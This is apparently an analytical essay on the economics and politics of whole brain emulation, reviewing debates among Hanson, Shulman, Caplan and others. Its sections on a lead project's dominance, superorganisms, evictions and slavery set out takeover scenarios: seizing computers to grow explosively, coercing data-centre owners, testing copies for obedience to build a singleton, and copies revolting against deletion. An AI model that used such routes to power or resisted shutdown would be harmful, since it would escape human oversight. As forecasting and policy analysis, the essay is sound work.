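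A copy could cope with poverty by running more slowly, which would cut its living costs far more than a human could cut spending on food. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) describes an emulation that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has savings of $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it could live indefinitely on 10 cents a year in interest, though it would experience only about a week every twenty years.

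Some people might earn a living from work that customers wanted humans to do. In Hanson's model, human wages rise with total output if such work keeps a constant share of the economy. With α* at 0.05, wages would first drop by four-fifths, then grow by about 30% a year and recover in five or six years. Hanson suggests that human servants could become status symbols for the rich. The number of these jobs would depend on the tastes of capital owners, and some people would be too old or ill to do them.

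A commenter on Caplan's review argued that people without emulations would be no worse off if the owners refused to trade with them, since they could keep trading with each other. That might be true for a community with its own farms and power supply. But someone who rented a home in a city would have to compete for space with buyers who had become far richer.

Charity is another possibility, and Hanson thinks emulations might offer poor humans the chance to become emulations themselves. Shulman doubted that this would give many people an income. Even if scans were free, almost everyone would lack the skills to compete with copies of the best workers.

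In 1994 Hanson advised people to buy shares and property before the change, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. Selling future wages would work only if people did it early, because once investors expected copies to take over a profession, they would pay very little for a share of a human's future earnings in it.

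## Whether the first developer could turn a lead into dominance

The lead project is the first company or state to run emulations for less than it would cost to hire human workers. For a while it would be the only supplier of copied labour and could become extremely rich. In November 2008, Hanson, Shulman and Miller debated whether it could also use its copies to stay ahead of its rivals and eventually overpower them.

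### The 2008 argument

In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson expects that nobody would fund an attempt at emulation with a 1% chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once it cost less than a billion. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was sane and cooperative but too expensive to employ.

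News of this success would attract enormous investment. Hanson could imagine few ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the nearest rivals would be using similar methods and be at most about a year behind. The leader would then look for shortcuts to make its emulation cheaper, and information about what worked would leak. The first group to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one, and a third group might end up with the lowest costs. Hanson concluded that the leader could grow very rich but would not be far enough ahead to take over the world.

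Hanson had already given the example of Douglas Engelbart's group, which built tools to improve its own tools. The group invented the computer mouse and, in 1968, demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. It understood where computing was going long before most people did, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson explains that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

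Shulman replied that the lead project could create that community itself. Once a copy of an engineer cost less than a new hire, the project could copy its best people instead of hiring. A copy could study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and the project could then duplicate that copy many times. Instead of a few thousand experts of mixed ability, it would have millions of excellent ones, limited in number only by the supply of computers.

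Miller thought the race would start well before emulations were cheap. A group with $300 million to spend on computing could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for 1,000 hours. An emulation running at a tenth of human speed would get only 100 hours of experience, but this could be enough to prove that it worked. Everyone would then expect cheap emulations to follow as computer prices fell. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions of dollars trying to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and carefully, but each would be better off hurrying, whatever the other did.

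Hanson objected that Miller and Shulman were assuming a total war, which can happen simply because people expect it. He argued that companies that expected each other to seek profits would trade, come to depend on each other and have little reason to fight. Shulman answered that peace was possible, but that in an unstable arms race it would require either treaties backed by inspections or trust in the leader's motives.

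### Shulman's growth model

Shulman put his argument into a simple model with three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and copies have spent on improving emulation design. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate:

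ds/dt = h × e(s)

Better knowledge lets the same computers run more researchers, who add to knowledge faster. Shulman did not specify how efficiency depends on knowledge. A convenient choice is e = k × s^a, where e is efficiency, s is knowledge, k is a constant, and a measures how strongly efficiency responds to knowledge. Doubling knowledge then multiplies efficiency by about 1.4 if a is 0.5, by 2 if a is 1, and by about 2.8 if a is 1.5.

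Starting from knowledge s₀ with fixed hardware, the solution for a = 1 is exponential growth:

s = s₀ × exp(hkt)

For any other value of a, it is:

s = [s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)hkt]^(1/(1−a))

When a is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but takes longer and longer to double. When a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and s becomes infinite at a definite date. No real project could reach infinity, but it might improve very quickly until it reached a physical limit.

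Suppose a project has built up 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and has enough hardware to run 10,000 copies. The table shows how much more efficient its emulations become, and what would happen with ten times the hardware.

| a | Efficiency after one year | The same, with tenfold hardware | Time to become ten times as efficient | The same, with tenfold hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 6 times | 18 years | 22 months |
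| 1 | 2.7 times | 22,000 times | 28 months | 12 weeks |
| 1.5 | 8 times | Infinite after 10 weeks | 13 months | 6 weeks |

With ten times as much hardware, everything happens ten times sooner for any function e(s), because the solution depends only on the product of hardware and time.

Shulman is right that steady doubling requires a specific function, since knowledge doubles at a steady pace only if efficiency rises in proportion to it. But he is wrong that each amount of hardware needs a different function. The same function gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware, and only the doubling time changes, from about eight months to 25 days in the example. Shulman also claimed that a tenfold increase in hardware would turn steady growth into an immediate explosion, but in his own model growth would become much faster and remain steady. Nor could the extra hardware turn diminishing returns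 into an explosion.

The value of a also determines whether a head start lasts. Suppose a rival with the same hardware starts a year after the leader. If a is 0.5, the leader is 1.5 times as efficient as the rival when the rival starts, but only 1.09 times as efficient nine years later. If a is 1, the leader stays 2.7 times as efficient indefinitely. If a is 1.5, that ratio keeps growing.

Nobody knows what *a* would be, and it would probably change over time. Hanson expected the first several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to be much harder. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding it well enough to improve the mind itself. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so developers could remove a lot. If he is right, the leader might pull ahead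 very quickly for a while, and then its rivals would catch up.

The model also treats a thousand people working for a year as equal to one person working for a thousand years. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a summary of a talk Sandberg gave with Shulman, argues that 10,000 researchers probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, because some steps depend on earlier results. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as much hardware would make research about 3.2 times as fast, not ten times.

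Copies could avoid some of this delay by running faster. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. Copies running at a thousand times human speed would have 4,000 years to think during a four-year lead. But the same hardware would run only a thousandth as many copies at that speed. Laboratory experiments and chip factories would also run no faster than usual.

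### What a project's own copies cost it

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. Suppose a copy uses $20,000 worth of hardware a year and could earn $100,000 working for someone else. If the leading project keeps the copy for research, it gives up that $100,000, and a rival could rent the same copy for the same price. The leader would therefore be richer than its rivals, but its research would not be any cheaper. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed, so the leader's early profits would not give it a lasting financial advantage.

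Shulman answered that the leader might not be able to rent out copies safely, because customers might steal the design or a government might seize it, which would threaten the leader's monopoly. A project that kept its copies in-house for this reason would give up very little by using them for research, so each would cost it only $20,000 a year. With $1 billion, it could pay for 50,000 researcher-years, while a rival that hired humans at $100,000 a year could pay for 10,000. Shulman also doubted that rivals could always borrow, since lenders need courts to enforce their contracts and a borrower that succeeded might become too powerful to sue.

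Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their code private and sell services. Shulman similarly suggested that copies could make music and computer games to sell online. This partly undermines Shulman's own argument, because if another copy could earn $100,000 making games, using it for research would cost $100,000 in lost income after all. But a secret project could sell only so many games before people became suspicious, so additional copies would probably earn much less.

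Hanson's argument also has a gap when property is perfectly secure. In the earlier example of a profession with a single template owner, the owner ran 6.25 million copies and charged $40,000 for each. To rent out one more, it would have to lower the price for every customer, so it would gain only $20,000 before paying for the hardware. An extra copy for its own research therefore costs the owner $20,000, while anyone else pays $40,000. But a twofold cost advantage would not be enough to dominate the world, since a well-funded rival could spend more.

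The rival would have more trouble finding experts than paying them. Even if it borrowed a trillion dollars, it might not find a million people who knew how to improve emulations. The leader could refuse to let its copies work on competing projects, even if it rented them out for everything else, and borrowing would then do little to help the rival.

Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on rivals getting either the leader's design or an equally good workforce fairly soon. With tenfold hardware and a = 1, the leader would be 2.3 times as efficient as when it started if the design leaked after one month, about 150 times after six months, and 22,000 times after a year. With a = 0.5, the figures would be 1.4, 3.5 and 6, so a few months of secrecy would matter far less.

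Rivals might get their workforce from AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, predicts that emulations will arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), if at all. If artificial general intelligence comes first, rivals could already be running millions of artificial researchers when the first emulation appears. Shulman's argument is much stronger if human experts are the only alternative to copies.

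### How much hardware would be waiting

The size of the leader's first workforce would depend on which obstacle to emulation was overcome last. If it was computing power, the first emulation would probably use most of the computing its developer could afford, and the developer could add copies only as new chips arrived. If it was scanning or neuroscience, computers would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and the developer might be able to run a huge number of copies at once. *Why early singularities are softer* calls this second case a "hardware overhang".

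Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen research times, budgets and computing needs. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Using a different dataset of past computer prices changed these figures to 32%, 51% and 17%. When hardware came last, $1 million of computing would run at most one copy at first. Across all the scenarios, the most common results were below 1,000 copies, but about a quarter were in the billions. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses and questions how seriously to take the most extreme results.

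The amount of warning would differ too. If hardware were the obstacle, Sandberg expects working emulations of smaller animals to give advance warning. A breakthrough in neuroscience, however, could come suddenly after years of no apparent progress.

At present, both scanning and hardware would hold a project back. By the earlier estimate, a simple human model would need 4,500 to 9,000 current chips, so a data centre with a million chips could run only about 110 to 220 copies. Shulman's millions of copies would need billions of these chips. But if a good scan took another 30 years and computing prices halved every two years, the money that now buys a million chips would pay for 3.6 to 7.3 million copies. Scanning is so far behind that a large surplus of hardware seems quite likely by the time a scan is ready, unless AI systems are already using that hardware and the lead project has to outbid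 their owners.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that early emulation would probably be safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson partly agreed with this reasoning during the debate. He expected a fairly smooth change if scanning and brain models were ready well before computers were cheap enough to run emulations. But he accepted that if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when computing already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked. This was close to Shulman's scenario, although Hanson still thought the group would be more likely to seek profits than to fight.

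Cheap hardware would help the leader's rivals as well. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his views that a surplus of computing power gives small projects a better chance and that emulations could extend the lead of whoever developed them first. Both could be true, since cheap computers would multiply the leader's workforce at once, and later the workforce of anyone else who obtained the design.

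### Seizure by a government

Shulman did not think a government would let a company keep such a technology. Copies could push human wages below subsistence and upset the military balance, so he thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the project. He thought governments were less likely to leave it alone than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

Nationalisation would also solve the project's hardware problem, because a government could give it a large share of the country's data centres. Copies might cost nearly $100,000 a year each when they first became cheaper than engineers, so a million would cost almost $100 billion a year. A large state could afford that if enough computers existed.

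A company that feared seizure would have to find hardware without attracting attention. Shulman suggested that, besides selling games and music, it might secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled data centres. It could prove what it had by producing long, original pieces of writing faster than any human. It might then win their help with promises, persuasion, threats or blackmail.

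A project like this would be hard to keep secret from the start, because scanning a human brain would probably need a large industrial operation even with much better methods than today's. Miller also expected the first developers to want the prestige of announcing their success. A government would therefore probably know the project existed, though officials might not realise how important it was until copies became cheap.

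Seizure might still fail, because staff could send a template abroad before the government took the buildings and computers on its territory. Fear of seizure could also do harm, even if no seizure happened. A company that expected to lose its technology would have less reason to rent out copies openly and more reason to hide them, and lenders would be more reluctant to finance it. Shulman's economic argument works best under these conditions.

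Nationalisation would probably stop a private owner from ruling through copies, but the state would then control the emulations and data centres as well as an army.

### Theft and leaks

A thief who stole an emulated engineer's template, and had the software and enough computers, could run a full workforce of copies who remembered how the project worked. Someone who steals the plans for a jet engine, by contrast, still needs engineers who can build one. Each member of its own staff that a project copied would add another file containing its secrets.

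Stealing a template would take some effort. Earlier estimates put the memory needed to run a simple human model at 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. If a template were about that size, sending it over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take 12 to 24 days. Staff at a well-run data centre should notice such a transfer, but an employee could carry the data out on a few dozen large drives. The thief would not need the original brain images, which would be about a million times larger.

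Shulman argued that organisations can keep important secrets for at least several months, citing Google and the investment firm Renaissance. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work secret from the Nazis but not from the Soviet Union, because some of its scientists were communists. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people might leak less. It could also keep every copy inside its own data centres and let only finished work out, so its secrecy would depend largely on computer security.

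A theft would weaken the leader's monopoly, but it could be terrible for the stolen copies. The 1994 warning was about slavery, and in *The Age of Em* Hanson adds the risks of torture, exposed secrets and lost investments.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that the danger from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights over computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software, which would also make it harder for one project to get far ahead. But they warn that openness may be more dangerous if computers cannot be made secure.

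Shulman's model helps explain why stolen computing would be so dangerous. The model keeps hardware fixed in the short run. If the copies instead spent part of their time breaking into other people's computers, and each year of a copy's work captured the same amount of hardware, hardware would grow along with knowledge. Growth would then accelerate without limit for any a above zero, at least until there were no more computers to take, so even a project with strongly diminishing returns to research could expand explosively. A company that bought its hardware would have to wait for factories to make it.

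### From a technical lead to power over others

A project with much cheaper copies would still have to turn them into power over other people. Shulman described how a state might do this. It would scan a few capable and loyal people, test their copies thoroughly and run them in its data centres. Some copies would control military robots, while others would watch the population. The government would then be safe from rebellion, though an attack by a foreign power would still mean nuclear war. The remaining copies would do billions of years' worth of research, build new industries within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The state would then be a singleton, a single power able to prevent any challenge to its rule.

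The domestic part of this story is more convincing. A government that already had an army, a police force and large data centres could use copies to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders, provided the copies obeyed. Taking over the world would be much harder. Shulman's timetable requires new factories within days, but his growth model doesn't show that research could produce them that quickly. Other nuclear powers might also threaten to attack before the leader was ready, especially if an early demonstration had given them years of warning.

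Hanson thought the leading nation might become as dominant as Britain once was, but expected self-interest to discourage it from destroying others. Shulman replied that powerful groups often spare weaker ones because they can trade with them or tax them. If copies were cheaper than people, the leader would gain less from trading with other nations or taxing them. Hanson answered that cheap emulations, unlike nuclear weapons, would be useful for much more than war, and that most countries would adopt them to make money. But a state that could safely disarm its rivals could use emulations to do that and also make money from them.

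### What stored brains would add to a lead

A custodian's preserved brains would give it an advantage only if other developers had trouble getting brains. If scanning machines were the scarce input, its frozen patients would not help, because the custodian would still have to wait for the machines. Whoever owned the scanners would decide which people to scan first. Sandberg notes that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations.

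If software were the last obstacle, existing scans would be much more valuable than brains still in storage. The owner of several hundred finished scans could start running them as soon as the software worked, while a rival might need years to make its own. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer because it would increase the number of emulations at the start. A larger number would do little to spread power if one custodian owned all the scans.

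Stored brains might be especially useful to a secret project, which could not advertise for volunteers willing to die. A custodian that began scanning its own patients might attract less attention than a search for volunteers. However, few of those patients would know anything about emulation, so the project would have to retrain their copies before they could help with the research. The project would not need the patients if one of its own engineers was willing to be scanned.

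## Whether the copies would obey their owners

A project with millions of copies would still have to get them to obey. Copies of human beings might refuse orders, do poor work on purpose or turn against their owners. Rulers have always faced the same problem with ordinary people. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, police who will make arrests and officials who will pass on instructions, and may fall from power if enough of them refuse. Someone planning a coup has to recruit helpers, any of whom might give the plan away.

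Copies of a few loyal people, or obedient AI systems, could take over these jobs. A ruler who had either would need much less cooperation from everyone else.

### How one template could supply a loyal workforce

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms describes how a project might produce copies it could trust. The project would save the state of an emulation with suitable loyalties, then run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. Because experience can change anyone's values, each copy would work only briefly and then accept deletion, and a fresh copy of the saved state would replace it. The project could make any number of copies with the same motives, and they could work together even where no law or contract bound them.

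Some people might accept deletion because they would not regard it as death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, as long as a copy from the previous evening carried on. Other people might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

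Shulman also gives economic reasons to expect superorganisms. Experimenting on copies might bring larger gains than starting each short task with a fresh copy at its best. A company could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best performer as the next template and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, although Shulman expects most of these changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill. Superorganisms would improve faster because copies that wanted to stay alive would not agree to such experiments.

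Superorganisms could also limit their own numbers without help from the courts. In the earlier example of a single profession, members of a superorganism could keep to the most profitable number, 6.25 million, and spend the profit on more research. Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market, because even a modest advantage would let them outbid other emulations for hardware. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that did not.

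Members of a superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, although the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people on the attacking side would face a 90% chance of death. Members of a superorganism would regard the loss much like everyday deletion, since the winner could use the spoils to build new hardware and run new copies on it.

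This example works only if copies make up nearly all of the attacker's population. Any human residents would face a 90% chance of death, so a government that cared about them would have the usual reason to hold back. Retaliation would also destroy power stations and chip factories, which, unlike copies, can't be restored from saved files. To recover from a 90% loss, the attacker's economy would have to double a little over three times. This would take just over three months at Hanson's forecast of one doubling a month, but almost seven years at one doubling every two years, and a third country could attack in the meantime.

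### Lasting tyranny or enforceable treaties

Shulman thinks a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a few saved states, and perhaps assign one copy to watch each of the other residents. At the earlier figure of $20,000 a year per copy, watching 50 million people this way would cost $1 trillion a year. If computing prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $31 billion a year after a decade.

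A government could use such a force to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or to maintain what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human regimes change partly because their officials age, lose faith and retire, but copies restarted from the same saved state every day would do none of these things.

The same methods could help hostile states keep agreements. Suppose two countries agree not to develop a dangerous technology, but neither will admit inspectors who might be spies. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from both governments. They would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and every member could watch the team's sensory feeds and raise the alarm independently. The team could send only short, public messages, which would make it difficult to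 pass secrets in code. After an inspection, the operators would return the team to the state saved before it began, so it would remember no military secrets.

More countries could join until the arrangement amounted to a singleton. Shulman thinks emulations might want this because otherwise competition could force them to adopt productive but risky changes to their minds, until their descendants lost everything earlier generations valued. The character of the first emulations would therefore matter a great deal, and Shulman recommends choosing and testing them carefully.

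### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, by pointing out that evolution and human organisations both achieve much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

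Hanson also expected copies to adapt to their work. One might spend years learning to manage a factory while another learned to negotiate contracts, and there may be no easy way to merge what they had learned into a single mind. An employer who always returned to one central template would lose much of this learning, and the copy that was best on average might be far worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so selecting copies for extreme loyalty might make them less mentally agile.

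Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Superorganisms would need property law anyway, to stop other groups from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying it internally would cost little extra. Hanson conceded that workers copied from one highly trained template would find it somewhat easier to share values, but he saw no reason for this to spread to all of civilisation.

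A reader of the post added that the content of the shared values matters too, because a million copies who all believed that the individual comes first would function poorly as a superorganism.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about the economy as a whole. Firms that let copies specialise would probably do better than firms that reset them every day, so competition alone need not turn most emulations into superorganisms. His reply is less persuasive about a government that wants a reliable security force. Guarding a building or watching a camera requires little day-to-day learning, and a ruler might accept less agile guards if they never changed sides. Contracts would not help someone plan an illegal seizure of power, since no court would enforce them, but Shulman had mentioned political action as one of the areas where shared loyalty can replace the law.

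Even after testing, almost all the copies might refuse at once in a situation that nobody had tested, because copies of one saved state tend to react alike. If a project staged the same confrontation for 1,000 copies and none refused to shoot, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% would refuse in a real confrontation of the same kind, but the result might not hold for other situations. An ordinary army contains many kinds of people, so some refusals are likely, but a mutiny by everyone at once is very unlikely. A ruler could reduce the risk of mass refusal by using several templates, but would then have to find several people to trust.

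Ambitious rulers might be tempted to trust only copies of themselves, but these copies would share their desire for power, and each might think it should be in charge. In the 2008 debate, Hanson warned against assuming that similar minds get along, citing twins who fight and ideologues who split into factions.

### The eviction dilemma

Loyalty would matter to ordinary investors as well as rulers. In the 2008 post on eviction that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman asks how millions of copies of Alice would react when copies of Bob, the better-trained programmer, took their jobs. The Alices live in a Google server farm and know that the company will soon shut them down. They are a close group of skilled programmers, and many other emulations expect the same fate. They might look for allies and try to take enough wealth from investors to stay alive.

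Shulman argues that the ability to use force depends more on numbers, skill and access to weapons than on legal title. Investors would therefore lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make whole groups of copies submit to deletion. But a project with that kind of control could use it to build an obedient population and establish a singleton. Either outcome would rule out Hanson's scenario, in which humans live comfortably on their investments in a competitive world with no single ruler.

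Hanson replied in a post, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He noted that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Most of these societies were not totalitarian. He also thought that lenders would plan ahead, and that if copies were free, a lender might have to promise each one a retirement at slow speed in a cheap virtual world, perhaps forever. Societies that rarely had revolts even without this promise would have an advantage.

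He then listed six ways to prevent revolts. They vary in how much they would help someone who wanted to rule by force.

| Hanson's measure | Would it help someone seize power? |
|---|---|
| Fit bodies with devices that can track and disable them when repossession is due | Yes, because whoever controlled the devices could disable opponents |
| Introduce better workers gradually, so that potential rebels find it hard to act together | Very little |
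| Avoid placing copies that will become obsolete together on nearby hardware | Slightly, by keeping opponents apart |
| Train copies of each person in several ways, so that the whole group never becomes obsolete at once | Very little |
| Train emulations that have no history of revolt, even in simulations | Yes, because the same tests could select obedient soldiers |
| Let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and shut it down | Probably not, because it would spread control |

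In the comments, Shulman agreed that such methods could work and said his point was that Hanson's own scenario implied powerful means of control. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret, Stalin-like government project with a six-month lead could use them to establish a singleton. Hanson did not give a number but replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither practice comes close to producing a totalitarian world government. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how it might happen but would need several posts to explain it.

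It seems that an owner could have enough power over the Alices to evict them, as landlords today can evict tenants, but not enough to make them fight a war. Eviction requires only that the Alices do nothing while someone turns off their computers. To conquer a country, the owner needs copies that will use weapons, make plans and show initiative for as long as the campaign lasts, including when they could safely desert.

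Paying for retirement could also make evictions much less dangerous. If a copy costs $20,000 a year to run at normal speed, it would cost about $20 a year at a thousandth of that speed. At 5% interest, a fund of $400 would cover that indefinitely. Retiring a million Alices would cost $400 million, about as much as running them at normal speed for a week. A lender would be foolish to risk a war to save that amount. But the retired copies would be very easy to cheat, since a year would feel to them like less than nine hours.

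Landlords can evict tenants peacefully because the police and courts will support them, but landlords do not own the police. If copies replaced the police, whoever owned the mind they were copied from could decide which evictions to enforce and whose property to protect. The middle case avoids Shulman's dilemma only while no single owner of copies controls the authority that enforces evictions.

### Whether most copies would be docile slaves

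In 2016, Hanson argued at length with Bryan Caplan about what sort of people the copies would be. Caplan predicted that most emulations would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He reasoned that humans would initially choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither morality nor the law stopped them, self-interest would lead them to copy docile people and enslave the copies. Treating copies well would become more expensive as competition grew. Docile copies would also be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

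Caplan does not think emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans. In another Econlib post (2016), he predicts that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters.

His claim about selection does not require docile people to be common, because one suitable volunteer could supply a whole workforce. Hanson similarly concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery, copies of even one enslaved, productive emulation could fill every slave job. He therefore thinks the supply of willing or unwilling people matters much less than whether slavery is an efficient way to get work done.

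#### Fear and skilled work

The two economists disagree most about whether fear makes skilled people work better. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his first reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that employers who want creativity or careful thought use other incentives. He thought emulations were best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture.

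Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation mostly concerns workers who can quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and quickly produced a bomb. He accepted that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers were generally unproductive, but said the camps existed to crush enemies rather than maximise output.

The Soviet bomb is weak evidence that fear makes people work better. Spies in the Manhattan Project had given the Soviet Union a lot of help, and a single case cannot show how the same scientists would have worked without threats. It does suggest that people can do difficult technical work while afraid.

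According to Hanson's review of the history of slavery, owners tended to use complete control, enforced with pain, for rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton, and to give slaves in complex jobs more freedom. Hanson expects most work done by emulations to be complex. However, he also lists advancing on a simple front line in war as work suited to complete control. An owner who could not get good engineering out of frightened copies might still be able to use them as soldiers.

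Hanson also argued that slaves had usually been a minority even in societies where slavery was common, citing a figure of about 10% for the Roman Empire and the "US south". Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that slaves made up at least 25% of the population of Southern states, and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that his figure was for the whole United States. The South Carolina figure still shows that slaves can be the majority of a population where the law and the main industry favour slavery.

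Blattman notes that in a rebel army in Uganda, the recruits who stayed longest before running away were children, who were the easiest to threaten and indoctrinate. Adults with reasonable alternatives tend to escape violent masters, so slavery works best when masters control the legal system or can hunt down those who flee. The owner of a data centre would be in an even stronger position, because unless a copy found another computer to run on, its only alternative to work would be deletion.

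#### What an owner could know about a worker

Caplan also argues that some slave owners used rewards because they did not know how much each slave could produce and might set the target for a threat too high. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the top tenth would have to kill 90% of his slaves. Caplan thinks copying would remove this uncertainty. An employer could put a few dozen copies under extreme pressure, see how much they produced and threaten all the others with pain if they produced any less.

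This might work when many copies do the same short task. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the post, doubted that it would work for long, varied jobs. Copies running at about a thousand times human speed would experience several years between daily checks by a human owner. McCluskey compared the copies to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Faster managers might work for millennia without hearing from the owner.

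The owner could appoint other copies as supervisors, but would then have to trust them. Shulman's method could make Caplan's prediction more plausible because a small group of loyal supervisors might control a much larger group of workers who had no loyalty.

Slavery might also bring in very little money once wages had fallen. Caplan argues that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because the ability to quit gives workers a larger share of what they produce. But a free copy on the emulation subsistence wage would spend almost all its earnings on computing. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that if a copy earned only 0.1% more than its costs, spending that 0.1% on monitoring would cancel the gain from owning it. Another thought that the owner of a computer could rent it to an ambitious free copy and collect nearly all the copy's earnings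 anyway. These arguments give profit-seeking firms a good reason not to enslave copies, although a government that wanted soldiers would care less about the cost.

#### Docility as a handicap

In the Overcoming Bias post *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argued that slavery would be uncompetitive with free labor whether or not owners chose docile people. If slaves often rebelled, owners would suffer large losses. If owners chose extremely docile slaves to prevent this, the slaves would lack initiative and be bad at persuading or inspiring others.

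In an earlier literature review, Hanson found that psychologists associate docility with being more agreeable, more neurotic, and less open to new experience. Agreeable people tend to be more productive in most jobs and neurotic people less productive, while the effect of openness depends on the job. He concluded that neither modern employers nor past slave owners had cared much about docility.

Slave prices suggest that owners cared about docility more than Hanson allows. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* reports that in the mid-1850s a buyer paid more than $1,200 for a prime field hand, 55% more for a skilled blacksmith, and up to 65% less for a disabled or unreliable slave. The discount does not measure docility alone, because it also covers disability. But Hanson himself writes in his summary that buyers paid more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away.

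Owners might also try to make copies docile by altering the emulation itself. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed Hanson's book, expected owners to drug and lobotomise copies until they thought only about work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that human minds are not so easy to improve by removing parts. Workers who take breaks are more productive, a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and friendships help people succeed in organisations. This is a good reason to expect the first skilled copies to remain recognisably human, but it is less reassuring in the long run, because an owner could test thousands of alterations and keep the few that worked.

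Owners could test what motivates an engineer's copies by rewarding some, threatening others and letting a third group choose their own projects, then compare the results within days. Hanson is probably right that the best creative workers would not be terrified or extremely docile, but for simpler jobs, Caplan is probably right that some owners would find and copy people who rarely objected to anything.

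#### Docile copies and loyal copies

Docile copies and loyal copies would have different political effects. Shulman's trusted copies would serve a person or a cause, and might fight anyone who tried to take control of them. Caplan's docile workers would obey whoever controlled them, including someone who had stolen them or bought the company the day before. An army of docile copies would be a tempting target for a coup, since a plotter would need only the access codes. Loyal copies would be harder to steal, but they might turn on their ruler if they decided he had betrayed the cause.

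In his review on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that docile emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity even in the long run. His claim covers a revolt by the copies but not their use by one group of humans against another. Hanson is less confident that the copies would not revolt. After the two debated in public that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

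### Preserved people who never agreed to work

Hanson expects the first emulations to start out free mainly because they would be volunteers. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a summary on Overcoming Bias, he points out that early scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be the victims of murder. Preserved people fit neither description. They may have expected their custodian to revive them rather than put them to work, and because the law already regards them as dead, the custodian could scan them without persuading them or openly killing them.

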